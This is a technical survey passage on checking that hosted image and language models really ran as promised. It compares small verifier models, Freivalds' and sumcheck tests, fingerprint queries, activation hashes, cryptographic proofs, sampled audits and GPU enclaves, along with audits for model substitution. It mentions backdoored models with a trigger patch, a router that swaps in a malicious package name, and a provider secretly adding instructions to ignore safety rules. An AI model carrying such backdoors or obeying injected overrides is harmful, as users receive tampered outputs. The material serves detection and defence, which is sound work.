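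The two DenseNet figures together imply that the service model was about 50 milliseconds slower on the GPU than on the ordinary processor. The GPU's fixed start-up time when processing a single picture probably explains this. A busy server processes pictures in large batches, where a GPU has a much bigger advantage, so the verifier could lag further behind the service model in practice than in these tests.

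### Slalom and Chiron

Kumar and colleagues compared Fides with two designs from 2018 that give a stronger guarantee. Chiron runs the whole service model inside an enclave. Slalom, by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, runs the matrix multiplications, which make up most of a neural network's computation, on a fast untrusted chip. Its enclave checks each product and computes the remaining steps.

The check is *Freivalds' test*. To test a claim that AB = C, the enclave picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For example:

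- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns 51 in place of 50.
- With r = (2, 3), A(Br) is (104, 236), while Cr is (104, 239), so the test fails.

An r of (2, 0) would have multiplied the wrong entry by zero, and the test would have passed. When each entry of r comes from m equally likely values, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/m. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, computing the product takes a billion multiplications and testing it takes about three million.

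Fides's verifier was 4.8 to 26.4 times faster than Slalom's check and 1.7 to 25.7 times faster than running the whole model in the enclave, as Chiron does. Kumar and colleagues ran Freivalds' test on one matrix at a time, which made Slalom slower than it needs to be. But they also left out the time spent entering and leaving the enclave. Including that time would have favoured Fides, because Slalom has to enter and leave for every layer it hands over.

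For one of the three network families, running everything in the enclave took only 1.7 times as long as Fides's verifier, while Slalom's check took at least 4.8 times as long. Slalom's check therefore took at least 2.8 times as long as redoing the computation it was checking. The check should need far fewer multiplications than that computation, so the version Kumar and colleagues built was probably inefficient. In Tramèr and Boneh's own measurements, Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many pictures per second as an enclave that runs the whole network.

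At the low end of the comparison with Chiron, for one network family, the enclave could have returned the service model's true answer in only 1.7 times the time it took to return the verifier's result. Few clients would accept missed attacks and false alarms for such a small speedup. The case for a small verifier is much stronger at the high end, where the ratio is about 26.

### Interactive proofs

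Unlike Slalom, which relies on an enclave, an *interactive proof* relies only on mathematics. The server answers a series of random questions about its computation, and if it has cheated, its answers will almost certainly contradict each other. In 2017, Zahra Ghodsi, Tianyu Gu and Siddharth Garg presented SafetyNets, which applied the idea to small neural networks.

Its main tool is the *sumcheck protocol*, which lets a client confirm a long sum without adding it up. Suppose f(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y, and the server returns 9 as the sum of f over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

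1. The server sends the sum over y with x left open, which is g(x) = 7x + 1. The client checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The client picks a random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = 36.
3. The server sends f with x fixed at 5, which is h(y) = 16y + 10. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = 10 + 26 = 36.
4. The client picks another random number, say 4, and checks that h(4) = 74 equals f(5, 4), which it computes itself.

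To claim a total of 10, a server would have to send a false g, such as 8x + 1. The false line and the true one cross at only one point, so a check at a random point almost always leaves the server with another false value, which the last step exposes. Each variable takes one round, so a sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds. A matrix product is a collection of such sums.

The protocol handles only addition and multiplication, so SafetyNets squared the values between layers instead of using the functions found in ordinary networks, such as setting negative values to zero. A provider would have had to retrain its model to fit the proof. Newer systems avoid this by adding lookup tables for these functions, and several of the proofs described below still use sumcheck for the rest of the computation.

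### Fingerprint queries

A client can test the model on the server without checking any particular answer. VerIDeep, described earlier, does this with a few specially altered pictures. PublicCheck (2022) uses pictures close to the model's decision boundaries and makes them look like ordinary requests, so the server can't easily single them out. It can work without access to the weights, and in its developers' tests it detected every altered or compressed model with fewer than ten queries.

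Ten extra queries take very little computation compared with running a verifier on every picture. But like VerIDeep, they can't reveal an edit to one customer's answer. Fingerprints and small verifiers complement each other, since fingerprints are good at exposing a substituted model and Fides's small verifier checks every answer.

### Activation hashes with recomputation

Another approach is to record traces of the computation and check them later. TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) stores a compact summary of the values in a language model's last hidden layer. A checker runs the same model on the same text and compares its values with the summary.

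Comparing a recomputed output with the original requires some tolerance, because the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the last digits. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single digit changes. A checker can reproduce the output exactly if it knows the hardware, the software versions, how the server splits the model across chips and how many requests it processed together, but a customer rarely knows any of these.

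The check is faster than the original run because the checker already has the reply, and a language model can process finished text all at once but has to write it one token at a time. The checker still has to hold the full model. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TensorCommitments* that this requires the weights and a lot of GPU memory, and that the scheme reveals internal values of the model.

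One method lets the client check an answer without a GPU. The server publishes a *commitment* to its internal values, a short code that fixes them without revealing them. The client then asks the server to reveal the values for a few layers. For LLaMA2, committing and proving added 0.97% to the time of an ordinary run, and checking took 0.12%. Both figures are far lower than for full proofs, but the client examines only part of the computation, so the chance of catching a false answer depends on which layers it checks.

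*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a commitment to every internal value. The client picks one output at random and asks for all the values that feed into it. The client then checks the arithmetic with the true weights, picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input picture. A simpler test that checked single random values worked badly, because differences between models tended to appear only in the late layers.

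The path check takes the server milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. In tests on ResNet-18 classifiers and a language model, the check exposed every model that behaved very differently from the promised one, and two natural ways of forging the internal values did not defeat it. But the theory only covers cases where the operator substitutes a substantially different model. An operator might get away with a small change to one answer, which is where a client would most want a guarantee.

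Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method for a client that can use two servers, at least one of them honest. If the servers give different answers, the client compares their internal values halfway through the network, then repeats the comparison on the half where the values first diverge, until one disputed step remains. A network with 152 layers takes about eight comparisons. The client then checks the disputed step itself. This would resolve the earlier question of which server to believe after a mismatch, without using a third server or relying on the verifier model.

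### Full cryptographic proofs

A full proof covers every step and doesn't depend on trusted hardware, but when Kumar and colleagues wrote, such proofs were far too slow for a moving car. They cite 88.3 seconds to prove one prediction by VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier. They also cite *homomorphic encryption*, which computes on encrypted data. With it, one ResNet-50 prediction took about 970 seconds on special hardware, compared with a tenth of a second normally.

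Proofs have become much faster since then. According to Anchuri and colleagues, an earlier system, zkLLM, took around 15 minutes to prove the output of a language model with up to 13 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved all 64 layers of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, for a text of 4,096 tokens. That is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

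Producing the proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers. At public GPU prices, it costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, which implies the computation alone costs about 0.15 cents. The client must download about 135 megabytes and spend 19 seconds of processor time checking them.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the model's weights, while Sable does not. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), FlashProve is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation. Solberg puts the size of a proof at about 18.8 megabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters that uses 16 billion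 of them for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely next one after a passage of text, whereas a Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices between tokens.

Both systems prove that a modified version of the model ran. Proofs work with whole numbers, so the provider first has to replace the model's decimal arithmetic with integer arithmetic. Solberg's integer version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its scores on two standard sets of test questions were within two percentage points of the original's for the models tested. A client would probably be content with those answers, but the proof shows only that the integer version ran. Somebody has to measure separately whether that version is as good as the advertised model.

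### Checking only a random sample

A provider can reduce the overhead of any check by applying it to a random share of answers. With a small verifier, this saves little and greatly delays detection. In the earlier example with 9% false alarms, a client needed about 720 checked queries to notice an operator who altered 5% of answers. If the client checks only one query in ten, it must send about 7,200 queries to notice, and by then the operator has altered about 360 answers instead of 36.

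Sampling works much better with exact checks, where a single mismatch is enough to reveal a false result. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents VeFIA, a system that combines sampling with exact checks. It is designed for two companies that hold different data about the same customers and run a model jointly. For example, a bank may decide whether to approve card payments with the help of a payment company, which runs its own part of the model and could return false results.

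VeFIA places an enclave on the payment company's machine. The company's ordinary hardware processes all the requests, and the bank secretly tells the enclave which ones to repeat. The enclave runs the model's first layers, a third company's server runs the rest, and the bank compares the two sets of results. The trusted run uses the same model, so its results match if the payment company is honest, and the tests produced no false alarms.

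To avoid extra delay, VeFIA repeats only as many requests as the slower trusted route can finish in the same time:

W = (time for all requests on ordinary hardware) / (time for all requests on the trusted route)

If the company alters a share K of N answers, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − C(N − KN, WN) / C(N, WN)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table shows how many answers the company must alter before this chance reaches 99.99%.

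| Data | Requests | Share repeated | Altered answers needed | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 21,969 | 34.4% | 24 | 0.11% |
| Card fraud | 170,589 | 39.6% | 19 | 0.01% |
| Medical images | 17,687 | 0.42% | 2,068 | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35% | 2,423 | 16.2% |

Huang and colleagues summarise their results as near-certain detection once 5.4% of answers are false. This figure is an average of four very different cases, so it describes none of them well. It also uses measured thresholds, which are lower than the formula allows. For CIFAR-10, the measured threshold is 11.2%, where the formula gives a detection rate of about 99.8%. The researchers probably ran too few trials to distinguish this from 99.99%. The calculated thresholds average 7%.

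The method works very well for the small networks that process bank records. For pictures, the enclave is so slow that it repeats only about one request in 290. If a small verifier needed a twentieth of the computation, the enclave could check 7% of pictures in the same time. It would flag far more of the altered ones, but it would also bring back false alarms.

Sampling is safe only if the operator can't tell which answers the client will check. In Fides, the picture goes to the enclave first, and an operator who monitors the processor could probably see whether the verifier is running. The enclave could instead store the pictures and check some of them after the service model's answers have gone out. This delayed check could still lead to a penalty, but it would come too late to stop a car from acting on a false answer.

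The same issue arises when a system proves only part of one computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a language model's run into chunks. The server commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, then proves the first and last chunks plus a random selection. For a model with 70 billion parameters, proving 5 of 163 chunks took 1,259 seconds.

Only three of the five proved chunks were chosen at random. If one of the other 161 chunks is false, the chance of proving that chunk is 3/161, or 1.9%. If the server cheats this way every time, it takes 160 independent audits to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A server that makes the random selection itself can also retry until the selection misses the false chunk. On a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore recommend that the random choice come from outside the server, after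 the server has committed.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, checks whole requests but very few of them. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, reveals its identity after receiving the answer and demands evidence that the promised model produced it. In the prototype, this evidence came from rerunning the model in a processor enclave, which took 400 to 900 times as long as the original run on a GPU. If the auditor selects one request in 100,000, even a 900-fold slowdown adds less than 1% to the total computation. The record-keeping needed for every request reduced throughput by at most 1%.

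This low overhead depends on the server's motive for cheating. Guo and colleagues assume that a provider cheats to save money and therefore cheats on at least 10% of requests. With 3,000 audits a day, they expect to catch such a provider within a month. An attacker who wants to change only one particular answer would almost certainly go undetected.

A client could combine the methods by demanding a proof whenever a small verifier raises an alarm. If the false alarm rate is 9% and a proof takes 50 times as much computation as the original run, the proofs alone would raise the total computation to 5.5 times the original. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for the proofs to add only 5%.

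### Putting the whole model in an enclave

The hardware has changed most since DeepDyve and Fides. Fides protects only a small model because enclaves used to be small and slow. Huang and colleagues cite enclaves that run models six to seven times slower than ordinary execution. The desktop processor they used allows about 128 megabytes of protected memory, which would have fitted Fides's compressed verifier but not its ResNet-152 service model. Newer Intel server processors offer up to 512 gigabytes of it. Kumar and colleagues' test server had 64 gigabytes, enough for any of their service models.

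Nvidia has since extended the enclave to the GPU. The GPU computes at close to its normal speed, and most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the data that moves between it and the main processor. In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, running a whole language model this way reduced throughput by 4 to 8% on an H100 and by about 1 to 3% on the newer B200 when well configured. The people who measured the B200 work for a vendor, so independent figures would be welcome. Guo and colleagues cite a loss of about 20% on the H100, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the set-up.

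The low overhead of GPU enclaves greatly weakens the original case for a small verifier. If an enclave reduces throughput by 5%, a provider needs about 105 GPUs to do the work of 100. DeepDyve added between 3% and 37% to the computation, depending on the dataset, and two of Fides's three verifiers have about 40% as many parameters as the model they check. A GPU enclave can therefore add less overhead than the check it replaces. It also returns the large model's own answer, causes no false alarms, works on ambiguous pictures and can hide the picture from the operator.

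Small verifiers are still useful where GPU enclaves aren't available. Guo and colleagues note that only certain Nvidia chips have them, and that companies using Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's chips would need an expensive redesign. Fides also allows a customer's laptop or phone to act as a server, and such a device may only have an enclave large enough for a small verifier. GPU enclaves and the enclave that protects a Fides verifier are both vulnerable to the physical attacks described earlier, so that weakness isn't a reason to prefer Fides.

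### A correctly run model can still be backdoored

An enclave that holds a backdoored model still produces a valid attestation. Proofs and recomputation have the same limit. Lim and Yong write that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". In the yellow-square example, the client would receive "speed limit" for a stop sign, along with a valid proof.

A clean verifier might reveal this because it never learned to associate the yellow square with speed limits. It would probably output "stop", and the client would see a large divergence on a picture that looks easy. This is an advantage over every exact method described above.

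A verifier distilled from the provider's model may inherit its backdoor, so a verifier meant to catch such a backdoor needs separate training on separate data, preferably by someone other than the provider. A separately trained verifier also disagrees with the provider's model more often when nothing is wrong, so it would work best as an addition to a GPU enclave. The enclave would rule out tampering by the operator, and the client could treat the remaining disagreements as a reason to look at the picture again.

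The table compares the methods. Costs come from different models and hardware, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | What it guarantees | Cost | Access needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small verifier (Fides) | The answer is plausible, with some errors | One run of a smaller model in an enclave; up to 130 ms of delay beside a GPU | Provider trains the verifier and detector | Edits on ambiguous pictures; mistakes both models share |
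| Sampled trusted rerun (VeFIA) | Widespread tampering comes to light | No added delay; 0.35–40% of requests repeated | Enclave, third-party server and the model | Rare tampering |
| Matrix tests (Slalom) | The promised model ran | Few multiplications, but one enclave crossing per layer | Enclave with the weights | Backdoors already in the model |
| Interactive proof (SafetyNets) | The promised model ran | Several rounds of messages; retrained model | Client needs the weights | Backdoors already in the model |
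| Fingerprint queries (VerIDeep, PublicCheck) | The right model answered the test queries | About ten queries | Original model, to prepare the queries | Edits to single answers |
| Activation hashes (TOPLOC) | The recorded values fit the promised model | A faster rerun on a GPU | Full weights | Differences within the tolerance |
| Sampled proofs and path checks | The checked parts are correct | Milliseconds to 21 minutes | Commitment to the weights and internal values | Errors in unchecked parts |
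| Random audits (IMMACULATE) | Frequent cheating comes to light | Up to 1% of throughput | Provider's cooperation | Cheating on a few requests |
| Full proof (Sable, FlashProve) | The integer version of the model ran | 41–95 times the computation | Commitment to the weights | Backdoors; differences from the advertised model |
| Whole model in a GPU enclave | The promised program ran | About 1–8% of throughput when well configured, up to 20% in other reports | Recent Nvidia hardware | Backdoors; physical attacks on the chip |

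## Does the idea carry over to language models?

A language model is also a kind of classifier. At each position in a text, it outputs a posterior over the next token, with one class for every token in its vocabulary. A small language model can read the same text and output its own posterior, so in principle a client could compare the two with any of the divergences described earlier. In practice, the comparison is much harder because of how language models produce and return their replies.

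### A reply is a sequence of samples

An undamaged image classifier always gives the same label for the same picture. A language model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it predicts, adds it to the text and repeats. Most questions have many acceptable replies, so two runs of the same undamaged model rarely match word for word. Always choosing the most likely token doesn't fully prevent these differences. *DiFR* cites a test in which a large model, run that way 1,000 times on the same input, gave 80 different replies because of small rounding differences on the server.

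DeepDyve responds to a mismatch by running the service model again. This fails for language models because the second reply would probably differ from the first whether or not anyone had tampered with the first.

A verifier can get around this by reading the service's reply instead of writing its own. It processes the prompt and reply together and, at each position, calculates the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. To measure a divergence, the client would also need the service model's posterior at the same positions. For a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, the posteriors for a 300-token reply would take about 90 megabytes at two bytes per value. Many services return only the text, and some add the probabilities of the top few tokens. From the text alone, the verifier can calculate its own probability for each token but not the service model's.

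An altered reply can also do more damage than a wrong label, because a coding agent may run whatever command it contains.

### Speculative decoding compares a small model with a large one

Many providers already run a small language model beside a large one, to save time. In *speculative decoding*, the small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Let p be the large model's posterior at some position and q the small model's. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Not-a-Bandit*, describe the basic procedure:

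1. The small model drafts several tokens, for example five.
2. The large model reads them all at once and calculates its own posterior at each position.
3. Working from left to right, the system accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the positive differences p(x) − q(x), rescaled to sum to one.
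5. If it accepts every token, it draws one more from p.

The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text the large model writes alone. The method is faster because the large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one.

The acceptance rate also measures how closely the two models agree. The probability that the small model drafts x and the system accepts it is

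q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the difference between them. Adding this up over the whole vocabulary, where p and q each sum to 1, gives

acceptance rate = ½ (1 + 1 − Σ |p(x) − q(x)|) = 1 − TV(p, q)

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The sign says…", and the only possible continuations are "stop", "yield" and "speed limit". With the posteriors from the earlier road-sign example, p is (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and q is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). The system always accepts a draft of "stop", which contributes 0.80 to the acceptance rate. It accepts "yield" just under half the time, adding 0.07, and "speed limit" three times in five, adding 0.03. The acceptance rate is therefore 0.90, and the total variation is 0.10, as before.

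A draft model with a high acceptance rate would therefore also make a good verifier. *LK Losses* (2026) proposes training draft models to raise the acceptance rate directly, and a provider could train a verifier the same way.

### Measured acceptance rates

*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026) reports acceptance on 500 mathematics problems for a large model with 7 billion parameters and a small one with 1.5 billion, both from the same family of reasoning models. It also reports results for a small model from another family. *VIA-SD* (Xian, He and colleagues, 2026) reports rejection rates for Google's Gemma 2 models on three collections of general questions, which the table converts to acceptance rates.

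| Large model | Small model | Text | Acceptance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B, same family | Mathematics, all tokens | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 7B | 1.5B, same family | Words such as "wait" | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 7B | 1.5B, other family | Words such as "wait" | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | General questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.17–0.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 2B | General questions | 0.55–0.76 | 0.24–0.45 |

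The Gemma figures equal the total variation only if the tests used the exact acceptance rule above. With a more lenient rule, the figures would understate the disagreement.

Total variation is the smallest possible probability that a draw from one distribution differs from a draw from the other, however the two draws are coordinated. At 0.08 per token, the models would differ on average on at least 24 tokens in a 300-token reply, even without tampering. If each token independently had a 92% chance of acceptance, the chance of accepting all 300 would be about one in 70 billion. A rule that rejected a reply at the first mismatch would therefore reject almost every long reply.

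The system accepted drafted numbers and mathematical operators at least 93% of the time, even with the small model from the other family. It rejected drafted words such as "wait", "however" and "check" far more often. At these words, a reasoning model may change direction, and several continuations are reasonable. They resemble the ambiguous pictures that cause trouble for Fides.

Meng also found that agreement doesn't decline over a long reply. In texts of up to about 12,000 tokens, acceptance was slightly higher in the second half than in the first. Subject matter affects agreement more than length does. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that draft models specialised in one field did much worse in others, so a provider would have to train a verifier on the kinds of request its clients send.

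Comparing only the most likely tokens would make agreement look worse than it is. When Meng raised the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9, which makes the choice of tokens more random, the share of drafted tokens that matched the large model's most likely token fell from 92% to 84%, but the acceptance rate fell only from 93% to 92%. As with image labels, near-ties probably account for much of the difference.

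A provider could watch its own acceptance rate for a sudden fall, which might mean one of its models has changed. This wouldn't help a client who distrusts the provider, since the provider's server calculates the rate.

### Many tokens and one altered word

A verifier that receives only text can calculate the *surprise* of each token under its own predictions, −ln q(x), and add these up. This is the cross-entropy from earlier, with the token in the reply in place of the service model's posterior.

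In a hypothetical example, the verifier's surprise averages 0.50 per token on text from the genuine model and 0.60 on text from a cheaper substitute, with a standard deviation of 1. If tokens were independent, the expected difference in total surprise would grow in proportion to the length of the text, while random variation would grow only with its square root.

| Tokens | Rise in total from a substitute | Standard deviation of total | Rise from one altered word |
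|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 6.2 |

The substitute is hard to distinguish from chance at 100 tokens but obvious at 10,000. In practice, evidence would build up more slowly because the tokens in a reply depend on each other.

The last column is for a router that changes a single word. Suppose the model wrote a command to install a well-known software package, and the router replaced the package's name with the name of a malicious one. If the verifier gave the real name a probability of 0.5 and the malicious name 0.001, the change adds ln 500, or about 6.2, to the total. In a 1,000-token reply, this is a fifth of a standard deviation. An altered word is harder to detect in a longer reply, although a substitute model is easier to detect.

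The client could instead look for the token to which the verifier assigns the lowest probability. But if one honest token in 200 is as improbable to the verifier as the false name, 99% of honest 1,000-token replies will contain at least one such token and trigger a false alarm. Checking only the command would reduce the false alarm rate to about 10% for a 20-token command. An attacker could then choose a package name to which the verifier assigns a fairly high probability.

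### No direct test so far

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a small language model, running on the client's prompt, catches altered replies from a large one. Such a test may exist under another name, but the closest published work measures something different.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to calculate *perplexity*, the exponential of the average surprise. It compared the average perplexity of collections of invented news stories by different OpenAI models. Its main method used other features of the text, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary, and could tell models apart. Both approaches compare large collections, so neither works on a single reply.

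Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *SVIP*. They used 90,000 prompts to train BERT, a small language model, to distinguish a 13-billion-parameter model's replies from those of six smaller models. On new prompts, BERT flagged 41% of the smaller models' replies as substitutes, but it also flagged 36% of the large model's replies, which is little better than guessing. This isn't quite a test of a verifier, because BERT judged only the finished text and didn't calculate what the large model should have written.

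*DiFR* tests the surprise score with a trusted copy of the service model as the verifier, which is an easier test than using a smaller model. Given enough text, the score could detect a model compressed to 4 bits. But when the researchers adjusted the compressed model's temperature until its average surprise matched the original's, detection fell almost to chance. A smaller verifier would have the same weakness and would also disagree more with the honest model.

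Some faults would probably be easy to catch. *DiFR* mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. Even a very small model should assign such characters a low probability.

### Replaying the reply with the same model

Most auditors use the claimed model itself as the reference, so an honest provider's output won't differ from the reference just because the models are different. DiFR also removes most of the randomness. Many servers choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's raw score and picking the candidate with the highest result. If the provider and the verifier start their random number generators from the same *seed*, they add the same noise and should choose the same token.

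The verifier runs its copy of the model over the prompt and the reply. At each position it finds the token w that should have won and compares it with the token c that the reply contains:

gap = (z_w + T·g_w) − (z_c + T·g_c)

Here z is a token's raw score, g is its noise, and T is the temperature. The gap is zero when the tokens match, which happens for more than 98% of tokens on an honest server. Most mismatches are near-ties that rounding has reversed, so their gaps are small.

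The researchers tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. Compressing only the model's stored record of the conversation is a subtler change than the 4-bit compression mentioned earlier, and it typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect instead of 300. When the provider and the verifier used different chips, the standard score failed to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 for one model.

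DiFR might also expose a single altered word. Suppose the real package name has a raw score of 5.0 and noise of 0.2, while the malicious one has a raw score of −3.0 and noise of 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the gap is 5.2 − (−2.5) = 7.7, far more than rounding would cause. The published tests don't cover this case. They average the gaps over many tokens and cap the largest, because they are designed to detect problems that affect the whole service. For batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, *DiFR* describes the result as a check on the whole batch, not on each reply.

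TOPLOC compares the model's internal values, which requires less text. A version of DiFR that also does this detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. However, a dishonest provider could write any text, run the genuine model over it and record the correct internal values. The check would pass because it only tests whether the values match the text, not whether the model generated it.

To use the main version of DiFR, an auditor needs the model's weights, and the provider must share its sampling seed. Without the seed, the auditor can request replies at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. A provider that noticed this could use the genuine model only for those requests.

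### Audits without a shared seed

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs the model's weights but not the seed. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the auditor collects one reply from the service and 100 from a trusted copy of the model. The trusted copy scores every reply by how high its tokens rank among the possible next tokens. The auditor then finds where the service's score falls among the 100 trusted scores. If the models are the same, it is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the 100 positions, one per prompt, should be spread evenly.

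The researchers varied the share of requests that the provider sent to a different model from 0 to 100%, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits, but at most 0.13 for models compressed to 8 bits. It is the area under a different curve from DiFR's AUC, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The test did better, at 0.86 to 0.90, when the provider secretly added instructions to the prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. It can therefore detect some tampering with the input, provided the provider does it often.

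Two methods from 2026 do not need the model's weights or output probabilities. When asked for a random answer, language models give some answers far more often than others, and which answers these are differs between models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models to name a random number, colour, animal and so on, using ten tasks in four languages. A model typically gave its most common answer 71% of the time. To check a service, an auditor collects answers from it and from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service, and averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of answers.

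With all 40 combinations of task and language, Bruckner could set the threshold so that the false alarm rate and the share of missed substitutes were both 7.3%. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, both were 10.6%. These rates come from comparing two halves of the same model's answers. Answers from different companies serving the same model may differ more. Of 34 such pairs, 10 had larger divergences than expected. Some of those companies may have altered the model, but others may only have used different software.

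*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method for detecting when a provider substitutes another model on only some requests. It uses a classifier trained on known models' replies to requests for random numbers or strings. The tests mixed replies from 17 commercial models, in 272 pairings of claimed model and substitute. In the 218 pairings where the two models were distinct enough to test, IRIS detected substitution 85% of the time when 30% of replies came from the substitute, using 80 queries and with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. The other 54 pairings were mostly of closely related models, and a provider looking for a cheaper version of the same model might well choose such a substitute.

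As the substituted share shrinks, the number of queries needed sometimes grows more slowly than in the earlier pooling example, where a tenth of the tampering required about 100 times the queries. If the genuine model almost never gives the replies typical of the substitute, a few such replies are strong evidence. In one analysis, IRIS needed about 8 queries for a 40% share and 64 for a 5% share, so an eighth of the substitution took eight times the queries. Zhang, Zhang and Qin count queries rather than tokens because a single long reply doesn't provide many independent tests.

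### A small network that reads hidden states

SVIP is closer in form to Fides, because the client runs its own small network. The provider runs the claimed model and returns its reply with a compressed version of the model's *hidden states*, the internal values it computed for the prompt. The client's network uses these to predict something the client already knows, such as which words the prompt contained, rather than the reply. The network was trained only on the claimed model's hidden states, so it should fail on those of another model.

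Sun and colleagues tested SVIP on five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters. The average false alarm rate was 3.49%, and the check missed fewer than 3% of substitutions with six smaller models. It takes less than a hundredth of a second per prompt. In a simpler version of the protocol, an attacker could calculate a vector that gave the right answer without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. The full protocol adds a secret to prevent it.

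SVIP checks the hidden states for the prompt, so a provider could still run the right model, return valid hidden states and then tamper with the reply.

### Why auditors use the claimed model as the reference

Auditors often look for changes that are smaller than the normal difference between a small model and a large one. According to *DiFR*, a slightly misconfigured model often chooses the same token as the original more than 95% of the time when both use the same seed, so the average total variation between them is below 0.05. In Meng's test, a small model and an honest large one from the same family were 0.08 apart. The two tests used different models, but the comparison suggests that a small verifier would have trouble noticing such a change.

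A copy of the claimed model removes most of this background disagreement, so DiFR and the rank-based test require one. Bruckner's method and IRIS instead take samples from a trusted service that runs the claimed model. SVIP needs the claimed model's hidden states to train its small network. A better reference requires more access to the claimed model, so customers of a closed service can use only the methods that work from samples.

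### Substitution is easier to detect than one edited reply

Substituting a model affects every reply, so an auditor can choose convenient questions and combine the answers. But like the fingerprint queries described earlier, these audits can't reveal an edit to a single reply. An auditor who asked for random numbers would correctly conclude that the genuine model was answering, and the developer would still receive the malicious command. The router that waited for 50 requests before altering anything would also have passed a short audit.

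Evidence about one part of a service may not apply to another. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put a hidden statistical mark in the reasoning summary that a model shows to users. They note that a valid mark in the summary doesn't by itself prove where the answer came from.

A digital signature would be a simpler way to detect edits by a router than any of these statistical methods. If the model company signed each reply together with the request, the client could detect even a single changed character without running a model. The signature wouldn't help if the company or an intruder on its servers changed the reply before it was signed.
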